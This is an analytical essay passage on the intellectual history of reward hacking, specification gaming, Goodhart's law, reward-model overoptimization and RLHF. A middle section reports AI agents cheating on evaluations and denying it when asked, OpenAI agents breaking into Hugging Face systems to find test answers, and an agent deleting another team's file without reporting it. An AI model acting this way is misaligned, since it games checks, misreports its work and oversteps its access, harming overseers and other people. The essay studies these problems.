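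Work on the general problem did follow *Concrete Problems*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines a proxy as hackable if some change in behavior raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. If an agent may choose among all possible behaviors, including random mixtures of them, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks behaviors exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards never varies. The reason is roughly that when two hillsides slope in even slightly different directions, some direction of travel leads up one and down the other. Kerr had nothing like this result. The 2022 paper cites both Krakovna's article and the 1999 paper on shaping.

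Still, the collections may have mattered less than progress in reinforcement learning, which improved quickly in the years around 2016. Better agents find more loopholes. Three people or groups gathered examples at almost the same time. Alex Irpan included some in a February 2018 essay on why reinforcement learning is hard, Lehman and colleagues posted their paper in March, and Krakovna posted her list in April. Her list started with about 30 cases and took her around ten hours over the first year or two. Without it, people would still have had much of the same material.

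Krakovna's list added an argument. People shown a single case tend to reply that the designer can just close that loophole, but Krakovna found that reply much harder to defend when there were fifty cases. Lehman and colleagues used many of the same anecdotes to draw the more cheerful lesson that evolution is inventive, though they also advised engineers to distrust their own measures.

### What customers would have forced anyway

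Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write code and carry out long tasks, and customers will complain if their agents fake results. This pressure would eventually have made cheating a research subject, even without alignment writers.

In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. All five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. The same month, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

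In December, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
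|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than specification gaming. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. Amodei and colleagues would have called that a negative side effect, which they listed as a separate problem.

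The range is good news in one respect, because it shows that models don't have to cheat half the time. One could credit alignment research for the low rates, but a company's history of such research evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate. OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best models, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and several of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* have worked at one or both. But three of the six wrote it at Google Brain, and Krakovna's group published its article at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst of all.

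The coverage reflects commercial pressure. InternetUA explains that independent figures help businesses judge the risk of using a model, and Cawley (2026) covered the results for TechRadar's business readers in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

Commercial incentives don't always lead to general research. Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that when a company's ad-placement system went wrong, the company could replace it and lose some revenue for a while. The incentive to find general remedies grows when a company trains one model for thousands of tasks, because it can't close every loophole by hand. Such training was rare in 2016 and common by 2025, so commercial pressure alone would perhaps not have led researchers to study specification gaming until about then.

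In December 2025, three researchers published a LessWrong post that benchmarked remedies for reward hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a paper on reducing reward hacking that had support from the chipmaker AMD, cites both that post and *Concrete Problems*, so its authors at least knew the alignment literature.

### Grades for the wish

| Contribution | Alignment writers | The literal wish |
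|---|---|---|
| Name | High | None |
| Prediction | Moderate | High for Wiener, low for later versions |
| Choice of problem | Moderate to high | Low |
| Method | Low to moderate | None |

The names are the clearest success. Amodei and colleagues made "reward hacking" a standard term, and Krakovna did the same for "specification gaming", though neither term comes from a story about wishes. The 2021 survey *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark and adopts its five problems. CSET's brief for policymakers, *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, explains specification gaming under that name.

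Wiener deserves a high grade for prediction because he was early and fairly specific. He described a machine that wins on points and loses what matters, which fits the boat well. Yudkowsky and Russell deserve little credit for the basic prediction, since the bicycle and the falling creatures came first. Alignment writers also predicted that the problem would get worse as systems improved, and the evidence on that is mixed. The model with the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test is one of the most capable, but an agent has now broken into another company's computers to find the answers, which no agent did in the 1990s.

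The genie story also explains recent cheating by models poorly. A genie takes the words of a wish literally and has no reason to hide what it did. A model that cheats and then denies it isn't behaving like the genie, unless it is mistaken about what it did.

The credit for choosing the problem depends on how long others would have taken to choose it. The collections of early 2018 suggest that researchers would have recognized the general pattern within about two years of *Concrete Problems*. Sustained work on remedies might not have started until companies needed it, in which case it started as much as nine years early. Most of that credit belongs to people who worried about AI, and little to the analogy of the literal wish, which Amodei and colleagues did not use. The Midas story may have brought some of those people into the field, but none of these papers can show that.

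The analogy contributed least to the methods. Potential-based shaping came from ordinary reinforcement learning, as did most of the cases of specification gaming. Alignment researchers added trip wires, the 2022 theorem and some of the recent benchmarks. Russell worked in both reinforcement learning and alignment, but he published his mathematical work on shaping fifteen years before he used the Midas analogy.

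## Reward overoptimization and Goodhart's law

The boat in CoastRunners exploited a score that people had written by hand. A reward model instead learns to score answers from human judgments, so it has errors that nobody chose or can list. Alignment writers use Goodhart's law to explain why training a language model too far toward a high reward-model score makes its answers worse, and Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurement of this effect. But several groups with no interest in AI safety had already found parts of the idea.

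### Targets, estimates and translation scores

The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1979 that the more a social indicator influences decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures." He had published versions of the idea since 1969. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns "will tend to collapse" when someone uses them for control. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats these as independent discoveries, with Campbell first.

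Campbell and Goodhart had somewhat different failures in mind. Campbell meant that people corrupt a measure when something they want depends on it. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, where a relationship between money and the rest of the economy might hold for years and then fail once a central bank relied on it to set policy, even if nobody cheated.

In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing about accountability, generalized Goodhart's remark to "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited him a year later and gave the rule the wording people now quote. Gao and colleagues use Strathern's wording but credit the modern formulation to Hoskin, which is slightly inaccurate.

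In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described a related result that involves neither targets nor cheating, which they called the optimizer's curse. Suppose three projects are all worth nothing, and someone estimates the value of each with an unbiased error whose standard deviation is 1. The project that looks best will have an average estimate of about 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed. With ten projects the figure is 1.54. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy was to move each estimate toward what one believed beforehand, and to move noisier estimates further.

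Meanwhile, researchers in language processing kept running into the problem. They usually graded translations with BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and summaries with a similar score called ROUGE. In 2016 a team at Google used reinforcement learning to raise the BLEU score of its translation system. The score for English to French rose by about a point, but human raters saw no improvement. In 2017 Romain Paulus and colleagues trained a summarizer to maximize ROUGE. Of the versions they compared, it got the best ROUGE score, but readers found its summaries the least readable.

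In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI replaced ROUGE with a reward model trained on people's preferences between summaries. As training raised the model's score, people at first liked the summaries better, then liked them less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were on that team, so its result isn't independent of alignment. The 2016 and 2017 results probably are, and they suggest that anyone who optimized a language score and then asked people about the output was likely to notice a gap between the score and people's judgments.

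### Four kinds of Goodhart

On December 30, 2017, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted a taxonomy of Goodhart's law on LessWrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed it into a short paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal when someone optimizes the proxy. The basketball examples in the table come from MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2018).

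| Type | What goes wrong | Example: height as a proxy for basketball skill | Older relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses lucky errors | A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6'3" | Regression to the mean, optimizer's curse |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme scores | The tallest person on record needed leg braces to walk | Extrapolation error |
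| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller | Correlation without causation |
| Adversarial | Others exploit the proxy for their own ends | Aspiring players lie about their height | Campbell's law |

Some of the paper's subtypes are less obvious. One causal failure does not require ignorance. A planner who knows exactly how wind varies across a region may fill the windiest area with windmills, which then slow the wind. One extremal failure comes from the measuring instrument. A wind gauge may be accurate up to its design speed but read too low above it, so a rule relating its readings to storm damage fails in the worst storms.

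The standard adversarial story is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) tells a similar story about French-colonial Hanoi, where officials paid for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

By the three tests for a new concept, regressional Goodhart is a new name for an old concept. Francis Galton described regression to the mean in the 1880s, when he found that very tall parents tend to have children who are tall but less so. Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse is the same effect applied to choices. Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart is "also known as" the "tails come apart" effect, and cite a 2014 LessWrong post. Their seven references don't include Smith and Winkler.

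But alignment writers knew about the optimizer's curse. MIRI's announcement refers readers to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on "Goodhart's curse." *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, which appeared four months after the taxonomy, explains that this curse combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse and is also called regressional Goodharting. By the summer of 2018 the alignment community had three names of its own for an effect that statisticians had known for more than a century.

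The other three types overlap less with older ideas. Manheim and Garrabrant describe extremal Goodhart as related to out-of-sample prediction, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The taxonomy adds that optimization itself pushes a system toward the region where the old data are no guide. Statisticians usually extrapolate on purpose, but someone who keeps picking the highest score may end up far outside the data without noticing.

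Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided, whereas *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest type to beat ("just use Bayes!"). Both can be right, because a Bayesian correction stops people from expecting too much of the project they choose but doesn't always change which one they choose. If every estimate is equally noisy and the projects looked equally promising beforehand, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so people miss the best project as often as before.

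The taxonomy's main achievement was to put these failures side by side, much as Merton did with unanticipated consequences. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart and the others originally discussed. The taxonomy soon reached people outside alignment. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes all four types before presenting case studies of online platforms and business practices.

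### A model in place of the human judges

A researcher could find out how far it is safe to optimize against a reward model by stopping at many points and asking people to rate the answers each time. This takes many ratings because the differences are often small. Gao and colleagues say that this expense had kept people from measuring overoptimization carefully, though they had often observed it.

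They got around it by replacing the people with a model. This "gold model" was a reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as better. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

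They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they generated $n$ answers with the language model and kept the one the proxy scored highest. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to give answers that score higher on the proxy.

As a measure of how hard they had pushed, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. If a procedure discards every answer outside some group that originally came up 1 percent of the time, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. The unit is called a nat. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is

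$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains why the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the original distribution is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. Picking the best of $n$ answers is roughly like sampling from the top $1/n$ of them, which would give $\log n$, and the second term is a correction.

Gao and colleagues define $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and set the average gold score of the original language model to zero. They found that the gold score $R$ closely followed

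$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling, and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each. In both formulas $\alpha$ sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization drags them down.

For a hypothetical case of best-of-$n$ sampling, let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, so that $R = d - 0.25d^2$. The slope is $1 - 0.5d$, which reaches zero at $d = 2$, where the KL divergence is 4. Solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 4$ gives an $n$ between 147 and 148.

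| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | True reward $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. The decline is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, and bringing the reward back to zero would take about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, which is one reason overoptimization matters more there.

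Individual results vary a lot around the averages. Gao and colleagues print the answers that a small proxy chose for the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, a tornado from 100, and a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored the tornado lower than the sponge, as one would hope, but it scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge.

The main limit of Gao and colleagues' experiment is that the gold model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, so the curves measure only how far a proxy departs from another model. In a forum post about the paper, they say that the remaining gap between the labels and what people actually want plausibly contains most of the difficulty.

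### What the curves showed

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score for a given size. More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made less difference than the researchers expected. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

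Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model to try to prevent overoptimization. In this experiment, the penalty raised the gold score no more than stopping training earlier would have, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The best evidence for the best-of-$n$ formula is that it correctly predicted new results. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula still fitted. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, since many curves that agree up to 1,000 will disagree at 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Its slope is infinite at the start, which can't be right, and the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse or required another adjustable number.

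### An old formula that cannot explain the fall

Gao and colleagues then interpret their curves with Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. For regressional Goodhart, they let the proxy score be the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, with both following bell curves. If the proxy score is $c$, the expected true score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

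If both averages are zero and the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a proxy score of 4 gives an expected true score of 2. This is ordinary regression to the mean. The proof for this case cites only standard properties of the normal distribution, so the formula is old, although the paper's name for it dates from 2017.

The formula can't explain the experiment's main result, which is that true reward fell as the proxy score rose. Under these assumptions, a proxy score of 8 means an expected true score of 4, and one of 12 means 6. True reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

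Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart was mostly responsible. As optimization continues, the language model produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, even when answers are far too long. They had seen optimized models produce such answers in other experiments.

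When a reward model fails through shortcut learning, "extremal Goodhart" and "distribution shift" are nearly two names for the same thing. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's course on training with human feedback instead calls overoptimization a measurement problem, not a generalization problem. That description fits the language model, which does get better at raising the proxy's score. But if Gao and colleagues are right, the reward model has failed to generalize.

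They did not test this explanation, and they acknowledge that the cause may instead be noise that doesn't follow their assumptions. Suppose that answers vary in true quality along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the proxy measures quality perfectly except that it gives one answer in a thousand, at random, a bonus of 10 points. The best of 100 answers, by the proxy's score, will on average be about 2.3 points better than a typical answer. The best of 1,000 will be only about 1.4 points better, because the sample will probably contain an answer with the bonus, which will score highest even if it is bad. True reward falls even though the bonus is pure noise, which makes this regressional Goodhart by the taxonomy's definition.

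In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which optimizing the measure too much is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on how often very large errors occur. A fall in true reward therefore does not by itself show that the answers have moved beyond the proxy's training data.

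A reader of the forum post similarly doubted that the different kinds of Goodhart would separate neatly into the terms of a formula. Gao replied that some regressional Goodhart can be separated cleanly, under the paper's assumptions about noise, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry."

### Did the taxonomy shape the experiment?

Judging by its reference list, the paper looks like a product of alignment theory. About 20 of the 56 works it cites are by people who write about alignment, including Bostrom, Hubinger and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues, and an Alignment Forum post by Ajeya Cotra. Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, cited hardly any such works.

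The position of the references suggests a more limited influence. The introduction, methods and results cite work on language models, reinforcement learning and human feedback. Manheim and Garrabrant first appear in the discussion, after the results, and Bostrom, Hubinger and Cotra appear there or in the review of related work. The discussion has a separate heading for each of the four types in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, so the researchers certainly used it to organize their explanation of the results.

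Each part of the method has another known source. The gold model came from the InstructGPT project, and the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling came from the 2020 paper on summarization. Gao said they used KL divergence mostly because earlier work had. OpenAI's April 2022 post reported that, in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning usually reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall, and that best-of-$n$ sampling would need around 60,000 answers to reach that divergence. That is probably why the later experiment stopped at 60,000.

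The formulas didn't come from the taxonomy either. Gao and colleagues say they chose them "through experimentation" with their data, so someone who had never heard of the taxonomy could have fitted the same curves. In the forum post they describe only "initial correspondences" between the terms and the taxonomy, in which the gap between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy's score corresponds to regressional Goodhart and $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart.

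An experiment built around the taxonomy would probably have been designed differently. To separate regressional from extremal Goodhart, it could have added known amounts of random noise to a proxy's scores while keeping its training data the same, then varied the training data while keeping the noise the same. Gao and colleagues instead varied the size of the proxy and the amount of data, and either change might affect both types at once. They also say their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and they expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their results. The experiment could therefore distinguish at most two of the four types.

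They did use the taxonomy to interpret a prediction about retraining. Suppose a developer collects fresh comparisons and trains a new reward model several times along the way. If each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula gives a final score of

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

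With the invented values $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 8$, four rounds would raise the score from 3.8 to 6.6. The added term contains $\beta$ but not $\alpha$, so the researchers conclude that retraining reduces extremal Goodhart but does not affect regressional Goodhart. If true, this is useful for a developer to know, but the predicted score comes from the formula alone, and the taxonomy supplies only the names of the two effects.

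### From one curve to a theory

Later researchers tried to extend and explain the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar rise and fall with methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a mathematical treatment without the usual assumption of independence. It cites the 2018 taxonomy, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the CoastRunners post and the paper by Gao and colleagues.

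Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). They start with the simple problem of drawing $n$ numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and selecting the largest. When $n$ is large, that number is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. Since the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is close to $\log n$, the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues called this square root $d$, so the rising part of their curve is about what one would expect from picking the largest of many random numbers.

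The data set a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and only some fraction $p$ of those will be relevant to a given question. The comparisons therefore can't help anyone do better than picking the best of about $2pM$ answers. For a KL divergence of at most $K$, Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

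Once $K$ reaches the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this ceiling, so a developer who wants better answers needs many more comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 percent.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, varying $M$ over the same range. For the smallest proxy and best-of-$n$ sampling, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 percent. This is strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns. The evidence for the square root is mixed, because a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent and fitted slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. Without label noise, the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies.

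The theory explains why true reward rises and why it reaches a ceiling, but not why it then falls. In the proofs, the proxy is a Bayesian estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy yields, on average, exactly the true reward that the proxy predicts. True reward would then level off and stay level. This agrees with Smith and Winkler's remedy and with the advice in *Embedded Agency*, and it suggests that real reward models are overoptimized partly because they are not good Bayesian estimates. The theory doesn't explain the value of $\beta$.

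Aouad and colleagues cite Norbert Wiener for the general worry and Manheim and Garrabrant for Goodhart's law. They trace the square root of the divergence to 2016 work in ordinary statistics by Daniel Russo and James Zou, who studied the bias that arises when someone analyzes data in many ways and reports the most striking result. This bias is closely related to the optimizer's curse. Gao and colleagues did not cite Russo and Zou, so they may have found by experiment a pattern that theorists could already have derived.

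### Grades for Goodhart's law

| Contribution | Alignment writers | Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Moderate | High |
| Prediction | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Choice of problem | High | Moderate |
| Method | Low | None |

Researchers still use Goodhart's law as a name for the problem, but economists and other social scientists had made that name familiar long before alignment writers adopted it. Alignment writers added the four types of Goodhart's law. Mainstream papers now mention these types, but mostly as background, and the type that Gao and colleagues worked out mathematically already had a suitable name.

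Nobody predicted either formula, but Goodhart's law correctly implies that a reward model stops being a good guide once training targets it. The law gives no reason to expect true reward to rise at first, or to fall later instead of leveling off. Manheim and Garrabrant came closer to predicting that pattern in 2018, when they described optimization continuing until it becomes "ineffective or harmful." But that phrase covers both a plateau and a fall, and it appeared after the translation and summarization results of 2016 and 2017.

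Alignment writers deserve most credit for the choice of problem. Gao and colleagues said they hoped to help prevent dangerous misalignment in future systems, and their forum post invited applications from people interested in combining alignment theory with experiments. Goodhart's law also helped, since it supplied the title and opening of the April 2022 post.

The result probably arrived only a little earlier than it otherwise would have, perhaps by a year or two. OpenAI was already training models with human feedback, so it had a practical reason to measure the effect, and its summarization team had plotted a rough version of the curve in 2020. ChatGPT appeared about a month after the paper, and many other companies soon had the same reason. Whether they would have been using human feedback at all without alignment researchers is a separate question, which concerns the influence of those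 researchers more than that of Goodhart's law. Even a year may have been quite valuable, since developers could use the result immediately.

Gao and colleagues' method owes little to alignment theory and nothing to Goodhart's law. It combines existing reward models, a standard measure of divergence, and the common machine learning practice of fitting simple curves to experiments of increasing size. Their best contribution was the gold model, which made thousands of measurements practical, and they could have thought of it without knowing Goodhart's law.

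## Credit that runs through people and institutions

Gao and colleagues could study reward overoptimization in 2022 because OpenAI was already training language models on human judgments. OpenAI did so largely because Paul Christiano and other researchers who worried about advanced AI had gone to work there. Reference lists don't record that kind of influence, because someone who enters machine learning after reading an analogy about a genie will still mostly cite other machine learning papers.

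### Why people joined

Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent alignment researchers say Eliezer Yudkowsky's work was formative in their decision to join the field. It mentions his writings on risks such as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds better versions of itself, and his long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. This is decent evidence that Yudkowsky recruited people, but weak evidence that the genie or evolution analogies drew them in. Recursive self-improvement is a forecast about AI, not an analogy, and the novel is mostly about a boy wizard who reasons like a scientist.

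Some researchers give other reasons for their career choices. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, quotes estimates of how few people worked on AI safety, including one of fewer than 100 in 2017, and writes that such numbers helped convince him to choose the field. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Both had probably come across the analogies, but neither names them as the reason.

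Testimony of this kind also comes only from people who joined the field. To judge an essay's influence, we would want to hear from readers who went to work on something else, and from researchers who entered the field without reading it. It would also help to know what the recruits were working on before, because someone already studying unreliable classifiers might have written much the same papers without the essay.

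Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers say an essay drew them into the field. Without it, 60 would have joined two years later, 25 would have done similar research under another name, and 15 would have gone into finance. The essay then deserves credit for 15 careers and for two extra years of work from each of the 60, or 120 years in total. That is a lot, but much less than 100 careers. If half of the people it influenced would have found its wider argument convincing without the analogy in its first paragraph, the analogy deserves half of the essay's credit.

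The analogies probably mattered most to early recruits, who had few jobs or colleagues to attract them. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. One commenter on Ngo's essay doubts that the average MATS scholar knows the core arguments about extinction well. If that is right, many newcomers are joining a growing profession, and their papers are poor evidence of the influence of analogies such as King Midas.

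### Why Christiano worked on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of research that reached the mainstream through people. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on it from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, then train it to act in ways they judged well. He expected problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until nobody could stop it. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges, but nobody could test a remedy until the basic method worked. Most machine learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so the remedies didn't interest them.

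At OpenAI, Christiano considered starting with feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. The first project succeeded, but a prototype with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year, built a larger team that finished a language-model version in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products.

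None of the three analogies appears in this account. The literal-wish analogy may have helped indirectly, since the 2017 paper cites Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the worry that a system's objective may not match what people value. If nobody can write a safe wish, it makes sense to let the machine learn from people's reactions. But an engineer could reach the same idea after failing to write a formula for a good backflip.

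### Who else was working on it

The idea of training a program on human feedback was at least eight years old by 2017. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, in which a person watches a program play a game such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict those signals and chooses the moves it predicts the person will approve of. Leech lists TAMER, along with a 2014 method for active reward learning, among academic work that turned out to be relevant to alignment. By 2012 Riad Akrour and colleagues were training agents on people's preferences between different behaviors. Christiano and his co-authors say their 2017 algorithm follows Akrour's basic approach, and describe their main contribution as scaling it to deep neural networks and harder tasks.

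Other researchers were also scaling up the method at about the same time. Stone and a different group of colleagues published Deep TAMER, a neural-network version, in September 2017, three months after Christiano's paper and probably too soon to have been prompted by it. Florian Böhm and colleagues published a summarizer trained on a reward learned from human ratings in September 2019, the same month as the paper from Irving's team. Böhm's team had two years to read Christiano's paper, so their work is weaker evidence of independence. Alignment researchers therefore probably brought the method forward, as a research result, by no more than a year or two.

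That leaves the harder matter of when a company would have built a popular product with it.

### The argument over ChatGPT

Christiano published his account in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, partly to answer the charge that RLHF had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that the method wasn't very important commercially yet, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more important, it became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. In a footnote added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

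Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was far too low. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment. He also denied that rivals would soon have done the same. He said a year and a half had passed since GPT-3, and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built such a training system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. About two and a half years had in fact passed, which strengthens his argument.

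Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also objected that if one gives ChatGPT $10 billion of credit, and similar sums to the existence of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer and Microsoft's willingness to invest, the total soon exceeds the investment being explained. Shapley credit would avoid this, but neither of them tried to calculate it.

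Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained that he was counting $200 billion to $500 billion a year as AI investment, which made his $10 billion an increase of only 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was probably happy to accept that.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ChatGPT on investment | Up 2–5% | Up $10 billion |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
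| Importance of human feedback to ChatGPT's impact | Small | At least half |

The remaining gap in weeks comes mostly from two assumptions. Habryka thought money following ChatGPT would do three to five times as much to hasten powerful AI as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward that goal. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had set off a much fiercer race between Google and Microsoft. He described his multiplier as very uncertain, and Christiano said he hadn't thought much about his own estimate.

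"A few days" is the effect of one man's work, and "8–16 weeks" is the effect of a product. By Habryka's estimates, human feedback accounts for at least four to eight of those weeks. Neither of them estimated how much sooner the method itself arrived.

### How much did human feedback improve the product?

Their disagreement about the last row of the table is partly factual. In 2022 OpenAI released two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The first learned by imitating answers that people had written or rated highly, and the second used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was better by a real but modest amount. Several commenters thought average quality was the wrong thing to compare, because a company also cares about the worst answers its chatbot gives to people who are trying to embarrass it.

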